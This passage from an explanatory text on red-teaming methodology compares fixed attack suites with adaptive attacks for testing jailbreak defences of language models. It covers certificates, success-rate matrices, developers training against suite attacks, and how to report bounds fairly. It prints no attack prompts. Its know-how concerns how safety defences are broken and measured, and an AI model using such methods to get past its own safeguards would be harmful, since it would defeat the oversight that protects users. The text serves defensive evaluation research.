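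A certificate also applies to only one input. Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs for a list of examples don't cover examples outside it. A detector proven to catch 50 requests under every permitted change could still miss a different request.

### What fixed suites are good for

Fixed suites are still useful, because a single real success from even a crude attack disproves a claim that a behaviour is safe. AutoAttack exposed overestimates of robustness for nearly all the models it covered, without a new attack for each one. If an existing suite breaks most behaviours, a tester has little reason to spend weeks designing something stronger.

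Fixed suites also take less work and are easier to reproduce. An adaptive attack depends on the skill and patience of the person who designs it, so two teams may get very different results for the same defence. Preparing the attack can also take longer than the attack itself. Carlini and colleagues report that, for their 2018 study, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long re-implementing defences as attacking them. With a fixed suite, other researchers can rerun the same code and compare several defences under the same conditions.

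Critics accept part of this case. Tramèr and colleagues want papers to include non-adaptive tests as a sanity check, preferably in an appendix, but argue that no automated tool can evaluate every defence thoroughly. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and consider such tests of very limited use. That judgement seems right for a developer who wants to show that a defence works, but too harsh for a tester who wants to identify failing defences quickly.

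A standard suite can also become less useful as developers learn what is in it. They may train on its attacks, as in R2D2, which trains against GCG, or keep whichever design scores best. The suite remains reproducible, but a low ASR becomes weaker evidence that the defence resists other attacks.

### Adding an adaptive attack

A tester can combine the two approaches by adding an adaptive attack that stays within the threat model to the success matrix as another column. The lower bound stays valid and may become tighter.

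In the ten-behaviour example, suppose an adaptive attack breaks behaviours 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Its own ASR is 50%, below the 60% that A, B and C reach together, but adding it to the suite raises the best-of-all ASR to 90%. Replacing the suite with it would lower the figure to 50%, so the older attacks are worth keeping even after someone designs a better one.

Adding an adaptive attack to the suite gives a tighter bound but makes comparisons between defences less fair. If an expert attacked one defence for a month and a student attacked another for a day, the difference in scores would partly reflect the difference in effort. A paper can therefore report the fixed-suite ASR for comparing defences and the ASR with the adaptive attack included as the best available bound. RobustBench similarly has a separate column for the best known accuracy.

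If developers repair a weakness that an adaptive attack exposed, that attack becomes another fixed test, and the tester needs a new attack designed for the repaired defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner compare the final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data, because the result is no longer an independent check once developers have used it to change the defence.
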